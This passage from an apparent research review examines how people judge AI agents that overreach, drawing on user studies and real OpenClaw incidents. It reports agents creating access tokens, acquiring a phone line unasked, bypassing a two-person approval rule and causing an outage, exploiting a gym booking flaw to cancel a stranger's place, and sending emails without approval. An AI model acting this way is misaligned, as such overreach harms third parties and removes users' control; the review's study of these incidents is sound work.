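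Setting rules might also make people relax by giving them a feeling of control. At the end of the day, participants rated how much in control they felt. The ratings were high in all three groups, with no reliable difference between them, so if the rules did reassure people, the ratings didn't show it. People may also have read a request under their own rule as a sign that the assistant was obeying them, but this is a guess. The psychological explanations need evidence from other experiments.

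Participants in the automated-review group were told that the assistant would handle whatever seemed to fit the request and ask when it was unsure. Each time it asked, they therefore had a small hint that the action might not belong to the task, and seven of the ten actions it asked about were overreach. They still approved overreach slightly more often than people who had no such hint, although a difference of this size could be chance.

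### Prompt fatigue

The most familiar explanation for careless approval is prompt fatigue, in which people who face one request after another stop reading them. It probably affects people who use agents for long stretches. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of incidents involving agents and users' files. In 80 of them, the user had switched on automatic approval ("YOLO mode"), in some cases to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping the review when they were short of time. Some also described agents that did more than asked while staying inside the workspace the practitioners had opened to them.

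If someone approves an action out of fatigue, we can't tell from the approval whether they admired the action. Fatigue would be an alternative to the hypothesis that people approve because they mistake overreach for skill.

But fatigue doesn't explain Yan's results well. People who decided everything faced 18 requests each and approved the least overreach, while people with their own rules faced 10.9 on average and approved the most. Approval also didn't rise as the day went on. Among people who decided everything, it was 35% for the three cases of overreach in the afternoon and 29% for the three in the evening, though these were different actions. People with rules spent about nine seconds on each request, compared with about eight for people who decided everything, which doesn't suggest that they were rushing. We can't tell from an 11-minute session what happens after months of daily prompts,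 when fatigue could add to whatever produced these approvals.

### Requests that leave out the important part

People may also approve an action because the request doesn't give them the information they would need to refuse it. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* with 80 volunteers recruited through social media. Each volunteer decided whether to approve each of 12 requests from an agent, half of which would break a restriction the user had set at the start.

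In one scenario, a user tells the agent to send an auditor only summary totals. An attacker has hidden instructions in a supplier's note, and these lead the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file. The agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name looks ordinary, so the request seems fine to anyone who doesn't know where the file came from.

With an ordinary prompt, volunteers approved 55.0% of the violating requests. Another version of the screen added the exact details of the action, the user's original restriction and a log of every earlier step, and approval fell to 32.5%. A final version gave the same facts but connected them in one sentence about what the action would do, and approval fell to 24.2%. Only 20 people used each version, and the last drop could be chance. But the overall drop is large, and approval of legitimate requests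 fell only from 91.7% to 85.8%, so people were not just refusing everything.

Missing information can therefore explain a good deal of approval, at least when the danger lies in earlier steps. It explains less in Yan's experiment, where the request to "read your private messages" was explicit. Even with the clearest screen, people approved about a quarter of the requests that broke the user's restriction. They also took twice as long as with the ordinary prompt (a median of 33 seconds against 16) and found it more work, so in daily use the screen might cause the fatigue that leads people to turn prompts off.

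The main limit of all this evidence as a test of the hypothesis is that a person's approval doesn't show that they think the agent is competent. Someone who lets the assistant buy insurance may think it is clever, or may just want insurance. The agent also asked first, so people made the decision, and any action they approved was authorised. None of the seven actions in Yan's study involved a password, a new account, administrator rights or permission to keep running. In the school sale example, they are closer to asking local businesses for raffle prizes than to taking the office mailing password.

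### Plausible plans

In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 people judged whole plans as well as single actions. They worked through six everyday tasks with an agent that wrote a step-by-step plan and then carried it out. The tasks were making two currency trades, making a credit card payment, booking a television repair, setting an alarm, booking a return flight and planning a trip to Japan. The plans for the first three tasks had flaws, and the rest were correct. For each plan, participants said whether they trusted it to produce the right outcome.

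Among participants who could not edit the plans, between 79% and 97% trusted each flawed plan. One wrote, "The plans look nice, I do not find any space for improvement". He et al. think the clear, logical layout made the plans convincing. The hypothesis depends on a similar mechanism, in which signs of skill keep people from noticing a problem.

However, people were less gullible than the experiment makes them look. The currency plan put both trades into a single step, but the system could perform only one action per step, so one of the trades never happened. The tutorial had explained this rule, but few people would think to check for such a quirk of the software. The credit card plan also counted as flawed, yet it led to the right result more than 70% of the time for people who could not edit it, so someone who trusted it to work was usually right.

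About half the participants could add, delete, split or rewrite steps in the plans, but they were no better than the rest at deciding which plans to trust. Their edits improved the currency plan a little and made the three correct plans slightly worse. People with more experience of language models trusted the agent more and saw less risk in it, but they didn't judge the plans any more accurately.

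The agent ran on GPT-3.5, a model several generations old, and acted only in a simulation. More importantly, its plans failed to do what the user wanted rather than doing more than the user wanted. If people miss a step that will make a plan fail, they could also miss a step that opens a payment account. However, a strange step might be easier to notice than a missing one.

### Data the agent did not need

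Access to personal data comes closer to resource acquisition, because it can stay in place after a person grants it. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) recruited 205 people in the US to train an imaginary personal assistant. For each task, the assistant proposed to share certain data with a tool such as a travel booking service, and participants could allow or refuse this, either once or always. A quarter of the permission questions included data the task did not need.

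Wu and colleagues asked participants about their privacy concerns, then warned them at each decision that the assistant or its tools might collect too much information. Even so, 97% of participants shared unnecessary information at least once, and sharing too much was far more common than sharing too little.

Participants also said which data they thought each task required, which lets us distinguish misunderstanding from indifference. When they wrongly believed the task needed a piece of data, they shared it 78% of the time. When they correctly saw that it did not, they still shared it about 38% of the time. Most of the oversharing in the first case looks like an honest mistake about what the assistant needed. In the second, people knew the request went beyond the task and agreed anyway, much like Yan's participants. Both results can be explained without assuming that people were impressed.

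How sensitive the data was seems to have mattered at least as much as whether the task needed it. People unnecessarily shared the name of an online workspace in 89% of cases, but when the task required a child's name or a social security number, they withheld the name 65% of the time and the number 46% of the time. They gave permanent permission in 56% of decisions about entertainment and 22% of those about finance. This suggests people would object more quickly to an agent that touches something they consider private than to one that only exceeds its instructions. In the school sale example, the parent might object to the agent reading old emails but give little thought to its request to keep running.

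When the assistant began mistakenly asking for data it didn't need, the share of participants who permanently refused something rose from 68% to 79%, and fewer gave any permanent permission to share.

### No direct comparison

No published experiment appears to have compared how non-experts rate modest and expansive plans, but several come near it.

The closest evidence counts against the hypothesis. *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (2026) had 30 students and professionals, all familiar with AI agents, compare pairs of agents that did equally good work. In each pair, only one agent respected the user's wishes about when to ask and when to act, and participants chose that agent in 88.3% of comparisons.

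They also read logs of a simulated week. In one, a user tells a language-study assistant to get confirmation before adding anything to the calendar. The assistant asks on the second day, but on the fourth it adds a review session without asking. The session is correct and clashes with nothing. Across the logs, when an agent that had respected the user's wishes went against them, trust fell by an average of 1.86 points on a five-point scale. One participant saw no major harm but wrote that "my trust declined because it handled things differently from what was requested". Good results did not make up for the broken instruction. Similarly, 20 students in *Assistant or Actor?* (2026) regretted actions they had not seen in advance, even when they rated the outcome a success.

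However, the preference for the respectful agent reflects more than disapproval of overreach. In half of the paired scenarios, the user wanted the agent to go ahead, and the agent that ignored this kept asking. The user's wishes were also explicit, which made a breach easy to spot, whereas in Yan's experiment people had to work out for themselves that nobody had asked for a lounge pass. Finally, participants rated trust, which mixes competence, reliability and liking, rather than danger.

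AI judges behaved more as the hypothesis predicted the public would. When two AI models scored agents' work in similar scenarios, they gave Claude Opus 5 an average of 4.6 out of 5 for technical competence, although it had matched the user's wishes about whether to ask or act only 52% of the time.

Other experiments vary how proactive or autonomous an assistant is, but don't test how people respond when it asks to go beyond its task. *The New Social Image* (2026) showed people videos of a workplace assistant that varied in competence and proactivity, and they could tell the two qualities apart. But an assistant can be proactive without leaving its task, and the study was about how using AI affects a person's image at work. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (2025) described a hypothetical assistant to 274 Americans as either autonomous or not, then measured how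 threatened they felt and whether they supported bans on advanced AI. The participants never saw the assistant plan anything.

At least some experienced users see overreach as a fault. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, found 6,623 descriptions of agent failures in Reddit posts, 7.5% of which concerned an agent that had acted outside its task. But the researchers left out success stories, so they would not have counted a post by someone pleased that an agent had done more than they asked.

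## When do people stop approving and become alarmed?

Someone who doesn't mind an agent calling the airport unasked may still be upset when it sends an email in her name. Researchers have found several situations in which people object strongly to an agent's actions. Because the studies rarely changed one feature at a time, it is easier to say which situations alarm people than why.

### An email that nobody can take back

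In *Assistant or Actor?*, 20 computer science students used the open-source agent OpenClaw for five common student tasks. After each task, they rated the agent from 1 to 5 on how well it did, how much they trusted it and how much they wanted it to ask before acting.

| Task | Success | Trust | Wanted it to ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a tuition deadline in a folder | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
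| Compare three internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check that an assignment is ready to submit | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

*Average ratings from Assistant or Actor?*

The agent sent the email without showing it to the students first. All 20 raised this in their written comments, and 18 said they had wanted a preview. The researchers call this *delegation regret*, meaning that users regret letting the agent act without approval, not the quality of its work. One student thought it risky to send an unchecked email but added that the agent "did a good job with the information provided".

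The students' regret is weaker evidence about overreach than it first appears, because they had told the agent to send the email. They wanted to check it before it was sent. One acknowledged having given the instruction but still thought the agent should have stopped, in case he or she wanted to add or remove something. The quality of the work may also have contributed to the regret, since the email got the lowest success rating of the five tasks. The comment box also invited complaints by asking for the most confusing or risky part of each task.

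The schedule task came closer to real overreach. The agent saved a file that the students had not expected, and eight of the 20 said this surprised them. But on average, the students did not much want the agent to ask first (2.55). The file stayed on the computer, where anyone could delete it.

The researchers conclude that high stakes alone don't explain the reaction, because the students were relaxed about the assignment check, which the researchers considered the most serious task. But in that task the agent only said which file to submit, and the student kept the final decision. The email was permanent, would be read by another person, and was written on the student's behalf, so the experiment can't show which of these features caused the reaction. Everyone also did the tasks in the same order, which could also have affected how they reacted. Visibility may matter more than permanence,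 since people in Yan's simulation approved a public post less often than a permanent deletion under all three permission systems.

At the end, 14 of the 20 students rated OpenClaw more capable than an ordinary chatbot and 18 rated it riskier, so at least 12 thought it was both. This is some of the clearest evidence that people, at least those with some technical training, can see an agent's skill and its danger at the same time. Still, none of the students ruled out using it, though nine would have kept it to low-risk personal tasks.

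### Illegal means to an innocent goal

People judge an agent much more harshly when it commits a crime. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five online experiments with participants from the UK and the US. Everyone read a version of the same story, in which hackers' methods are used to drain hundreds of accounts at a fictional bank, causing millions of dollars in losses.

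In the first experiment, a user called Henry Brown asks an AI to "generate money quickly", and the AI decides by itself to hack the bank. Fifty people rated, from 0 to 100, how far Brown and the AI had each caused the losses, deserved blame and could have foreseen the result. The AI scored higher on all three: 80 against 42 for cause, 78 against 45 for blame and 68 against 38 for foreseeability.

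The second experiment divided about 160 people into three groups and varied how much the AI decided for itself. One group read that Brown told the AI to hack the bank. Another read that he asked only for money, as before. The third read that he told the AI only that he wanted funds for a political campaign. In that version, the AI concluded that money would increase its own influence, hacked the bank and moved the funds to accounts it had created and controlled.

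| Version of the story | Cause (AI / user) | Blame (AI / user) | Foreseeability (AI / user) |
|---|---|---|---|
| User orders the hack | 62 / 82 | 47 / 87 | 52 / 81 |
| User asks for money, AI chooses to hack | 80 / 51 | 74 / 50 | 69 / 42 |
| AI seeks influence and chooses to hack | 78 / 48 | 73 / 49 | 69 / 41 |

*Average ratings from 0 to 100, from Carro and Lagnado.*

Participants shifted blame from the user to the AI when the AI chose the illegal method, but they didn't blame the AI any more when it also chose its own goal. The version in which the AI chose both is close to a textbook case of instrumental convergence, and safety researchers would probably find it much more worrying than the version in which it chose only the method.

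This doesn't mean that laypeople are indifferent to power-seeking. The crime and the losses were the same in both versions, and readers may have assigned blame on that basis before considering the AI's motives. Brown's ratings also hardly changed, although in the last version he had asked the AI for nothing, which suggests that many readers were reacting to the robbery rather than to who had decided what. Most importantly, the researchers didn't ask whether the AI was dangerous or needed limits. A reader could blame both AIs equally for the robbery and still think the one that wanted influence was more dangerous.

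The results count against a simple version of the hypothesis, that people excuse whatever an AI does skilfully. Breaking into hundreds of bank accounts takes skill, but people still blamed the AI. In the first experiment, 26% of people's explanations for their ratings mentioned intention or foreseeability, 20% autonomy and 18% the breaking of a norm, compared with 6% for the AI's capability. But no group read about a clumsy hack, so we can't tell whether the skill softened people's judgement. The story also opened with the losses, so readers had no chance to be impressed by the money before they learned where it came from.

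Every version involved both a crime and a large loss. People might react very differently to an agent that broke a minor rule and made its user a profit, but nobody seems to have tested this. That case is closer to the school sale, where the agent takes a password and the gym fills up.

People also blamed the AI less than a person who did the same thing. In a third experiment, the AI told Brown to "generate money quickly" and he chose to hack the bank. Participants gave him an average blame rating of 94, compared with 74 for the AI when it had made that choice. A fourth experiment added a developer who had not done enough security testing. Participants rated the developer about as much a cause of the losses as the AI. They rated the user as less of a cause than before, but their ratings of the AI barely changed. This suggests that people who hold an AI responsible for its choices also hold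 humans responsible for failing to prevent them.

### People can only object to what they notice

Carro and Lagnado's readers knew exactly what the AI had done, but users of real agents often see only the finished work. In *Privacy Leakage Overshadowed by Views of AI*, Zhang, Guo and Li (2024) tested whether people notice a problem in work that looks good. They asked 300 US adults to write a message, such as a reply to their mother about how work was going, and then showed them an agent's version. The agent had searched the user's files and included sensitive information in its message, such as confidential details about the user's company in the reply to the mother.

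The researchers had not mentioned privacy, and 48% of people preferred the agent's version or thought both were good. On average, their own drafts had revealed 16% of the details they later rated as harmful to share. The versions they chose revealed 38%, or 55% if we count the agent's version whenever someone liked both. About 28% rejected the agent's message and gave privacy as a reason. Most of the rest explained their choice by other qualities, such as tone or wording.

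The researchers then listed the leaked details and asked people to rate how harmful each one was. The share who raised privacy as a concern about using such an agent rose from 15% to 37%. Much of the earlier calm therefore came from people not noticing, or not thinking about, what the message gave away. Most still didn't mention privacy, even though the questions had practically suggested it, so pointing out a problem doesn't alarm everyone.

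These results are close to what the hypothesis predicts, because people approved a well-written message containing a leak they would not have wanted. But the results don't show that the good writing hid the leak. To test that, the researchers would have needed to give some participants a badly written message with the same leak and see whether more of them caught it.

People who check an agent's work can still miss problems. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people who knew Python completed six small tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks, the agent's code passed the automatic checks but contained a hidden defect. In two others, the code failed the checks and a comment explained what was wrong. The instructions had warned all participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

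Participants readily found the defects that the failed checks exposed, but they fixed the hidden defect in 28 of 71 tasks. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed it, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. In interviews before the experiment, one regular AI user reported not looking closely at what an agent was doing "unless it is not working".

Overreach may be even harder to catch this way than a coding error, because the agent can do everything the user asked and also do something else. In the school sale, no failed check would prompt the parent to look further. The families would get their emails, and she would learn about the office password only if she read through the agent's steps.

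A visible failure may make people more careful, but perhaps not for long. Dissanayake and colleagues found that participants caught 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The numbers are very small, and the tasks differed in difficulty, though the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for difficulty. A loss of trust may last longer than the added care. *Foundations of Proactive Agents* found that when trust fell after an agent ignored a user's wishes, it did not necessarily return to its earlier level once the agent began respecting them again.

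### The worst failures are expected to be the hardest to see

Many users seem to know they could miss something serious. Mittal and colleagues studied what they call agentic delegation failures, in which an agent carries out a task in a way its user did not expect or want. They collected 163,487 posts written between January 2025 and June 2026 in eight Reddit communities, and used a language model to find and sort the failures. The model found 6,623 failures in 4,367 posts. The researchers divide the failures into 23 types.

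The type of failure closest to overreach is "unsanctioned scope expansion", in which the agent acts outside the task, and it made up 7.5% of the failures. In another 4.2%, an agent took a serious or hard-to-reverse step without asking, and in 1.3% it got round a security control. Users complained more often about agents that kept running without making progress (15.4%) or ignored an explicit instruction (13.0%).

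The 7.5% is a share of complaints, and the researchers left out success stories, so we can't use it to estimate how often overreach leads users to complain. If ten users were pleased for every one who complained about an agent rewriting files outside the task, the figure would still be 7.5%. The data show that some people see overreach as a fault, but not whether more people see it as skill. The posts also came largely from coding communities, whose members are not typical of the public.

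Mittal and colleagues then surveyed 73 people who used agents often, 45% of whom worked in software engineering and 32% in research. Each person read short scenarios about five of the 23 types of failure and rated each type from 1 to 5 on how serious it was and how easy it would be to notice. Types rated as more serious tended to be rated as harder to notice (the correlation was −0.61, where −1 would mean that the two rankings were exact opposites).

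People rated getting round a security control as the most severe type of failure, at 4.24, and it put them off further delegation more than any other type. Taking serious steps without asking was among the failures they considered both severe and hard to catch. Asking for permission when it wasn't needed had an average severity of only 1.93. This ranking is approximate because only 14 to 17 people rated each type.

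The survey described each failure to people before asking how easy they thought it would be to notice, so it didn't test whether they would have noticed it themselves. It is also unclear why people tended to see hard-to-notice failures as more serious. They may find a failure more serious because it is hidden, or serious failures, such as disabling a safeguard, may happen where users don't look.

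Even so, the survey suggests a different explanation for why users don't seem alarmed by overreach: they may not have seen it. When someone describes an agent getting past a security control, these users recognise it as serious, much as safety researchers would. But when their own agent does it, they may miss it because the result is good enough that they don't look further, even if the agent's skill doesn't impress them.

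### Does expertise make people harsher?

Nobody has compared how alarmed experts and non-experts are when shown the same overreach. Existing studies support narrower conclusions about expertise, and their findings are mixed.

Technical skill seems to help people find problems. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, the six beginners fixed 17% of the hidden defects and the seven advanced programmers fixed 57%. Participants who used AI agents more did no better than those who used them less. Skill at the work may therefore matter more than experience with agents, although groups this small give only a rough estimate of the difference. If the same is true of noticing overreach, a school secretary might spot the misuse of the office password sooner than a software engineer who uses agents all day.

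Experience can also make people less concerned. In Mittal and colleagues' survey, people who had experienced a type of failure rated it about 0.6 points less serious than people who thought it plausible but had never experienced it. They also found it easier to notice and were more willing to keep delegating. One participant rated an agent's boundary failure as only slightly serious despite having thrown away all the agent's changes and redone the work by hand.

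Perhaps experience taught these users that they could repair the damage. The researchers compare the pattern to a known effect in the psychology of risk, in which people give more weight to dangers they have read about than to dangers they have experienced. But the selection of the sample could produce the same pattern even if users had learned nothing. The survey included only people who still used agents heavily, so it would have excluded anyone who gave up on agents after losing important files.

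*Assistant or Actor?* suggests that less technical people would demand approval at least as strongly as the students it studied, because those students were unusually comfortable with AI. This is plausible but untested. Less technical people might also know less about what an agent can do with an email account, and so worry less.

### Losing something, and harming someone else

People might react more strongly when an agent spends their own money or deletes their own files, but none of these experiments tested this by comparing participants who bore a real loss with participants who didn't. The email in the student experiment went to a test account. Carro and Lagnado's readers had no money at stake because the bank was fictional, and the user in the story was not one of the victims.

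Zhang, Guo and Li's results weakly suggest that people care more about their own losses than about other people's. Participants rated leaks of their own personal information, such as money troubles or detailed travel plans, as more harmful than some leaks that affected others. In one of those cases, a therapist's agent posted details of a patient's recovery on Facebook. On average, participants who imagined being the therapist rated such leaks as less harmful, and some as not harmful at all. However, the scenarios also differed in their audience and the kind of information leaked, so whose information it was may not explain the difference in ratings.

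Harm to third parties is common enough in real incidents to be worth testing directly. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) examined 695 publicly reported incidents involving systems from chatbots to highly autonomous agents. In 261 of them, the system went beyond what its user thought they had delegated. In one incident, an Amazon agent that was supposed to fix a bug used an engineer's access to bypass a rule requiring two people to approve changes. It took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours, affecting people who had never dealt with the agent.

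Wang and colleagues classified what went wrong in each incident but did not classify how people judged it. Their sources collect cases that caused harm or public controversy, so they would rarely include overreach that pleased the user. In some incidents the agent harmed someone other than its user, but the incidents don't show whether users are less alarmed when that happens.

An experiment could test this with two versions of the school sale. In one, the agent charges £20 to the parent's own card without asking. In the other, it uses the school office's password to email every family. The second is a more serious breach and affects far more people, but it costs the parent nothing and helps her sale. If she objected more to the £20 charge, her reaction would be a poor guide to how dangerous the agent was.

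## How have people reacted to real agents that overreached?

Since January 2026, people have argued in public about several cases in which an AI agent appeared to overreach. Most involve OpenClaw, which most of the students in *Assistant or Actor?* rated both more capable and riskier than a chatbot. Participants in the experiments had nothing to lose, but real agents can embarrass their owners and harm strangers, so reactions to these cases avoid that weakness. However, it is often unclear what the agent did or what its user had asked for, and many of the people commenting earn their living from AI.

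### Praise on OpenClaw's own website

OpenClaw's *Shoutouts* page has more than 200 posts, nearly all enthusiastic. A few describe agents that obtained credentials, copied themselves or changed their own instructions, all behaviours that safety researchers look out for. In some of these cases, the owner had asked the agent to do this.

| User | What the agent did | Did the user ask for it? |
|---|---|---|
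| Infoxicador | Opened the user's browser and Google's cloud settings, and created an access token | Unclear |
| jdrhyne | Copied itself, so that three copies were running | Yes |
| hey_zilla | Added new skills and edited its own prompt | Unclear |
| xMikeMickelson | Worked out access keys, watermark removal and a full workflow | Asked only for a slightly "edgy" AI video |
| Hormold | Started a dispute with an insurance company | No, it had misread the user's reply |
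| HixVAC | Checked in with the user unprompted | No, but the software does this by design |
| bangkokbuild | Shut down the computer it was running on | Yes |

*Selected posts from OpenClaw.*

The owner of an agent called Brosef liked it so much that they wanted more than one, and Brosef worked out how to copy itself. The self-copying isn't overreach, though it sounds the most alarming.

The access token is harder to judge. Infoxicador wrote that the agent "realised it needed an API key", a code that lets one program use another, and got one through the owner's browser. Most people would probably consider this part of the job if the owner had asked the agent to connect a Google service. If the task was something else, the agent gave itself credentials that nobody had offered. The post lists the steps without praising them, and it reads as admiration mainly because OpenClaw published it among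 the testimonials. The owner may well have been impressed, but someone who was unnerved could have written the same words.

In contrast, hey_zilla was clearly pleased, and listed the edited prompt among the things that "just worked first time". An agent that can rewrite its own instructions could also delete a limit its owner had set, though nothing suggests that this one did. Many OpenClaw users want an agent that can extend itself, and several other posts praise it for building new tools on request.

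Hormold's post comes closest to the hypothesis, because the agent did something its user plainly hadn't requested and the user thanked it. The agent misread a reply and sent an email that started a fight with the insurer Lemonade, which then reinvestigated the case instead of rejecting it straight away. But Hormold called this an accident caused by a "wrong interpretation", so he was grateful for the result and did not mistake the error for skill. The closing "Thanks, AI" may also be a joke.

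Some people mention the danger even on a promotional page. One user called OpenClaw a way to control a computer "safely - but let's be honest totally unsafely". Another recommended running it in a Microsoft container, a sealed-off environment, which had stopped it from deleting every file on the desktop. A third, bangkokbuild, was delighted that the agent switched itself off when told to, as safety researchers would want.

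The people quoted are far from typical. They include the heads of Microsoft and OpenAI, and many of the rest write about code, servers and subscriptions to several AI models. One post is by a self-described "total non technical beginner", but it is about how addictive the software is and doesn't mention overreach. OpenClaw also chose which posts to publish, and it had little reason to include users who gave up after a bad experience.

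One of the posts compares OpenClaw to Auto-GPT, an open-source program from 2023 that used a language model to break a goal into steps and work through them with little supervision. The user was more excited about OpenClaw "than anything in AI since AutoGPT", which suggests that Auto-GPT had excited them too. But one person's memory from three years later can't establish how most people received it. It also doesn't show that anyone admired Auto-GPT for going beyond its instructions, since an agent that stays within its task can also be exciting to watch.

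### Henry's phone call

In January 2026, Alex Finn, the founder of an AI content company called Creator Buddy, posted that his OpenClaw agent had phoned him one morning without being asked. According to NDTV's *Won't Stop Calling*, Finn said that the agent, which he calls Henry, had obtained a phone number overnight from the communications company Twilio, connected itself to ChatGPT's voice service, and waited for him to wake up. In a video he posted with the story, Finn tells Henry over the phone to open YouTube on his computer, and Henry does.

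If nobody had asked the agent to get a phone number and a new way of reaching people, this was resource acquisition. Finn called the experience "straight out of a sci-fi horror movie" and complained that Henry wouldn't stop calling. He also asked whether people could now call this AGI, meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities. Taken literally, his post contains both a competence judgement and a warning judgement. But a frightened person would probably have disconnected the agent before filming it, and the horror language made the demonstration more exciting.

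The replies NDTV quotes were less admiring. One person thought it could go "from cool to really bloody creepy in a heartbeat", another mentioned *The Terminator*, and a third joked that Henry would soon take over Finn's account and tell everyone that Alex was fine. A fourth rejected the premise and called it "automation + permissions + persistence", because Finn had supplied the tools and removed the obstacles.

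There are good reasons to doubt that the call was unprompted. On the podcast Smart Business Revolution, another user, St Clair Newbern, described getting his own agent to phone him. He told it that he wanted to use voice, they tried several models together, and about 15 minutes later his phone rang. Newbern thought that Finn was "kind of bullshitting" and that Finn had told Henry what to do. Newbern's experience shows how such a call could happen, but he couldn't know what Finn had typed.

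In Scientific American's *OpenClaw*, the journalist Deni Ellis Béchard describes a similar experience. He told his agent to install whatever it needed to make calls and to ring him when it was ready. As he was finishing the article, he got a call from a Florida number, and a slightly robotic voice introduced itself as Cy, the name he had given the agent. An OpenClaw agent could therefore do what Henry did, though there is still doubt about whether Henry did it without being asked.

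OpenClaw's history also makes the choice of Twilio less surprising. Willison (2026), a software developer, found that OpenClaw began in November 2025 as a tool for relaying WhatsApp messages through Twilio.

Finn may also have authorised the call without asking for it specifically. In The Startup Ideas Podcast's *Clawdbot Clearly Explained (and how to use it)* (2026), which uses an earlier name for OpenClaw, he said he gives Henry detailed information about his life and business and tells it clearly that he expects it to be proactive. If he had told Henry to look for better ways of working with him, a phone call could fall within that instruction and not be overreach, even though it surprised him.

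Finn also benefited from the attention. Platformer's *Falling in and out of love with Moltbot* (another old name for the software) counts him among the "hypebeasts" whose videos promised that the tool would do remarkable things. His delight is therefore a poor guide to how an ordinary user would feel about an unexpected call from an agent, even if his story is true.

Other writers then changed the story as they repeated it. In Hyperight's *OpenClaw's Proactive AI Agents Are Messaging Humans and Organizing Themselves*, Henry calls to deliver a morning briefing. In the newsletter PROMPTED's *The AI That Called It's Human*, Henry gets stuck on a task and calls "to request more control over his computer systems". A safety researcher would consider these very different events. The newsletter's writer conceded that OpenClaw might be a security nightmare in the short term, but was impressed that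 the agent had found a way round an obstacle rather than stopping. This is one of the few examples of someone apparently admiring an agent for seeking more power, though NDTV's account of Finn's post doesn't mention the request for control.

In *OpenClaw*, the blogger expatriotic called the video "most likely staged" but still enthusiastically presented Henry as a modern Jarvis, the AI butler from the *Iron Man* films. The blogger also advised readers who cared about security not to install the software with its default settings.

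### When the agent is a nuisance

Chris Boyd, a software engineer in North Carolina, began using OpenClaw around the time Finn's story spread. Bloomberg's *AI Agent Goes Rogue, Spamming OpenClaw User With 500 Messages* (2026) reports that he had it send him a news digest at 5:30 every morning. After he gave it access to Apple's iMessage, it sent him and his wife more than 500 messages and spammed random contacts. Boyd called it "half-baked" software that somebody had "glued together haphazardly".

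Both men described an agent that wouldn't stop contacting its owner. Finn showed his off as science fiction come true, and Boyd dismissed his as a badly made product. Finn could use Henry's calls to give instructions, while the flood of messages from Boyd's agent helped nobody. This fits the idea that people are more forgiving of overreach when it looks skilful or useful. But Finn also had a business in AI and an audience to entertain, and Boyd had to explain the messages to his wife and contacts, so we can't attribute their different reactions to skill.

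Boyd's case also shows that a complaint about overreach may not be a warning judgement. He may have been worried about what a more capable agent would do, or he may only have wanted an agent that worked.

An agent that does good work can also alarm its user. In *I've been using an AI agent for a month*, Bhatia (2026) describes using an agent called Instinct to track flight prices, chase missing airline points and build an interactive wedding invitation that no vendor would make within his budget. Then, while he was still drafting a reply to a company's press representative, the agent sent the email without his approval. Nothing bad came of it, but Bhatia has since told the agent always to ask for permission, and the headline of his review describes him as "both impressed and terrified".

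His reaction closely resembles that of the students whose agent emailed a professor. He didn't conclude that the agent was less capable, and its usefulness didn't stop him from seeing the problem. But his job as a technology reviewer was to look for faults, and much of his fear was about privacy. He had given the agent access to his Gmail account and learned that disconnecting it would not delete what the agent had already stored.

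People seem to be least forgiving when an agent attacks someone. In February 2026, Willison condemned an agent that had publicly attacked a person's reputation to pressure them into accepting its code, and he asked OpenClaw users not to let their agents do the same. He objected to the attempt at coercion, which he considered much worse than an earlier case in which agents had pestered well-known programmers with unwanted "acts of kindness".

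### A place in a gym class

In August 2026, the Australian broadcaster ABC reported that an agent had broken a minor rule for its user's benefit and at a stranger's expense. None of the experiments included a case of this kind.

Information Age's *AI agent hacks gym to book workout* describes what happened when Andrew Bird, who works in AI in Melbourne, asked his OpenClaw agent to book him into a popular morning class. The agent got round the gym's booking limit and reserved classes months in advance. Bird then asked whether it could move him up the waiting list for another class, where he was fourth. The agent found that the booking software didn't check who was cancelling a place. It tested this by cancelling the place of the person at the top of the list, and reported that Bird was now third. Bird asked it to put the person back, but it couldn't.

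Bird had asked the agent for a class, but not to break the gym's limit. He had also asked about moving up the list, but he says he never meant to cancel anyone's place. Like the user in Carro and Lagnado's bank robbery scenario, he set the goal and the agent chose the means. The harm was smaller in his case, because a stranger lost a place in a pilates class rather than their savings.

Bird's own reaction was mixed. ABC described him as alarmed, and he told the broadcaster that the incident "certainly was a warning signal to use it responsibly", but that he hadn't beaten himself up about it. He was more generous in a blog post, which SigmaLive's *AI agent hacks gym to secure pilates class spot* quotes from a BBC report: "The bot was not malicious. It was helpful." This is the closest the coverage comes to viewing the agent as loyal, in that it put its user's wishes ahead of a stranger's.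 Bird went on relying on the agent, having it write a report on the security flaw and alert the people responsible.

Some people laughed, including one who summed up the hack on X and added "Lmao". Laughter is hard to interpret, because people laugh at clever tricks, clumsy machines and things that make them nervous. OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, told Information Age that the hack was a "pretty fun" case that showed how powerful agents can be. Of all the reactions, his comes closest to treating overreach as a sign of competence, but he isn't a layperson. He also said that the latest models from leading companies would usually refuse to behave this way, which suggests that he didn't see the behavior as a feature.

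Specialists were more likely to call it a warning. Niusha Shafiabady, a professor of information technology, called it a "textbook alignment failure", meaning that the agent pursued the goal in a way its user did not intend. But she thought the fragile systems that agents can exploit were the greater risk. The security expert Bruce Schneier had used this sort of example as a hypothetical in his talks. In *AI Genie in the Wild* (2026), he concluded that AI systems will find and exploit any vulnerability and that defences must improve quickly. Commenters on his post disagreed about whom to blame. One wanted the gym to expel Bird, if the story was true, and another expected AI companies to make sure users carried the legal responsibility.

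Engadget's *An OpenClaw agent reportedly hacked a gym's booking system* questions what responsible use of the agent would have meant. Companies advertise agents for booking things, and few customers would think to tell an agent not to hack anything. This is a fair point about the first request. It is weaker for the second request, to jump a queue, which the article leaves out, because someone who asks for that has some reason to wonder what will happen to the people in front.

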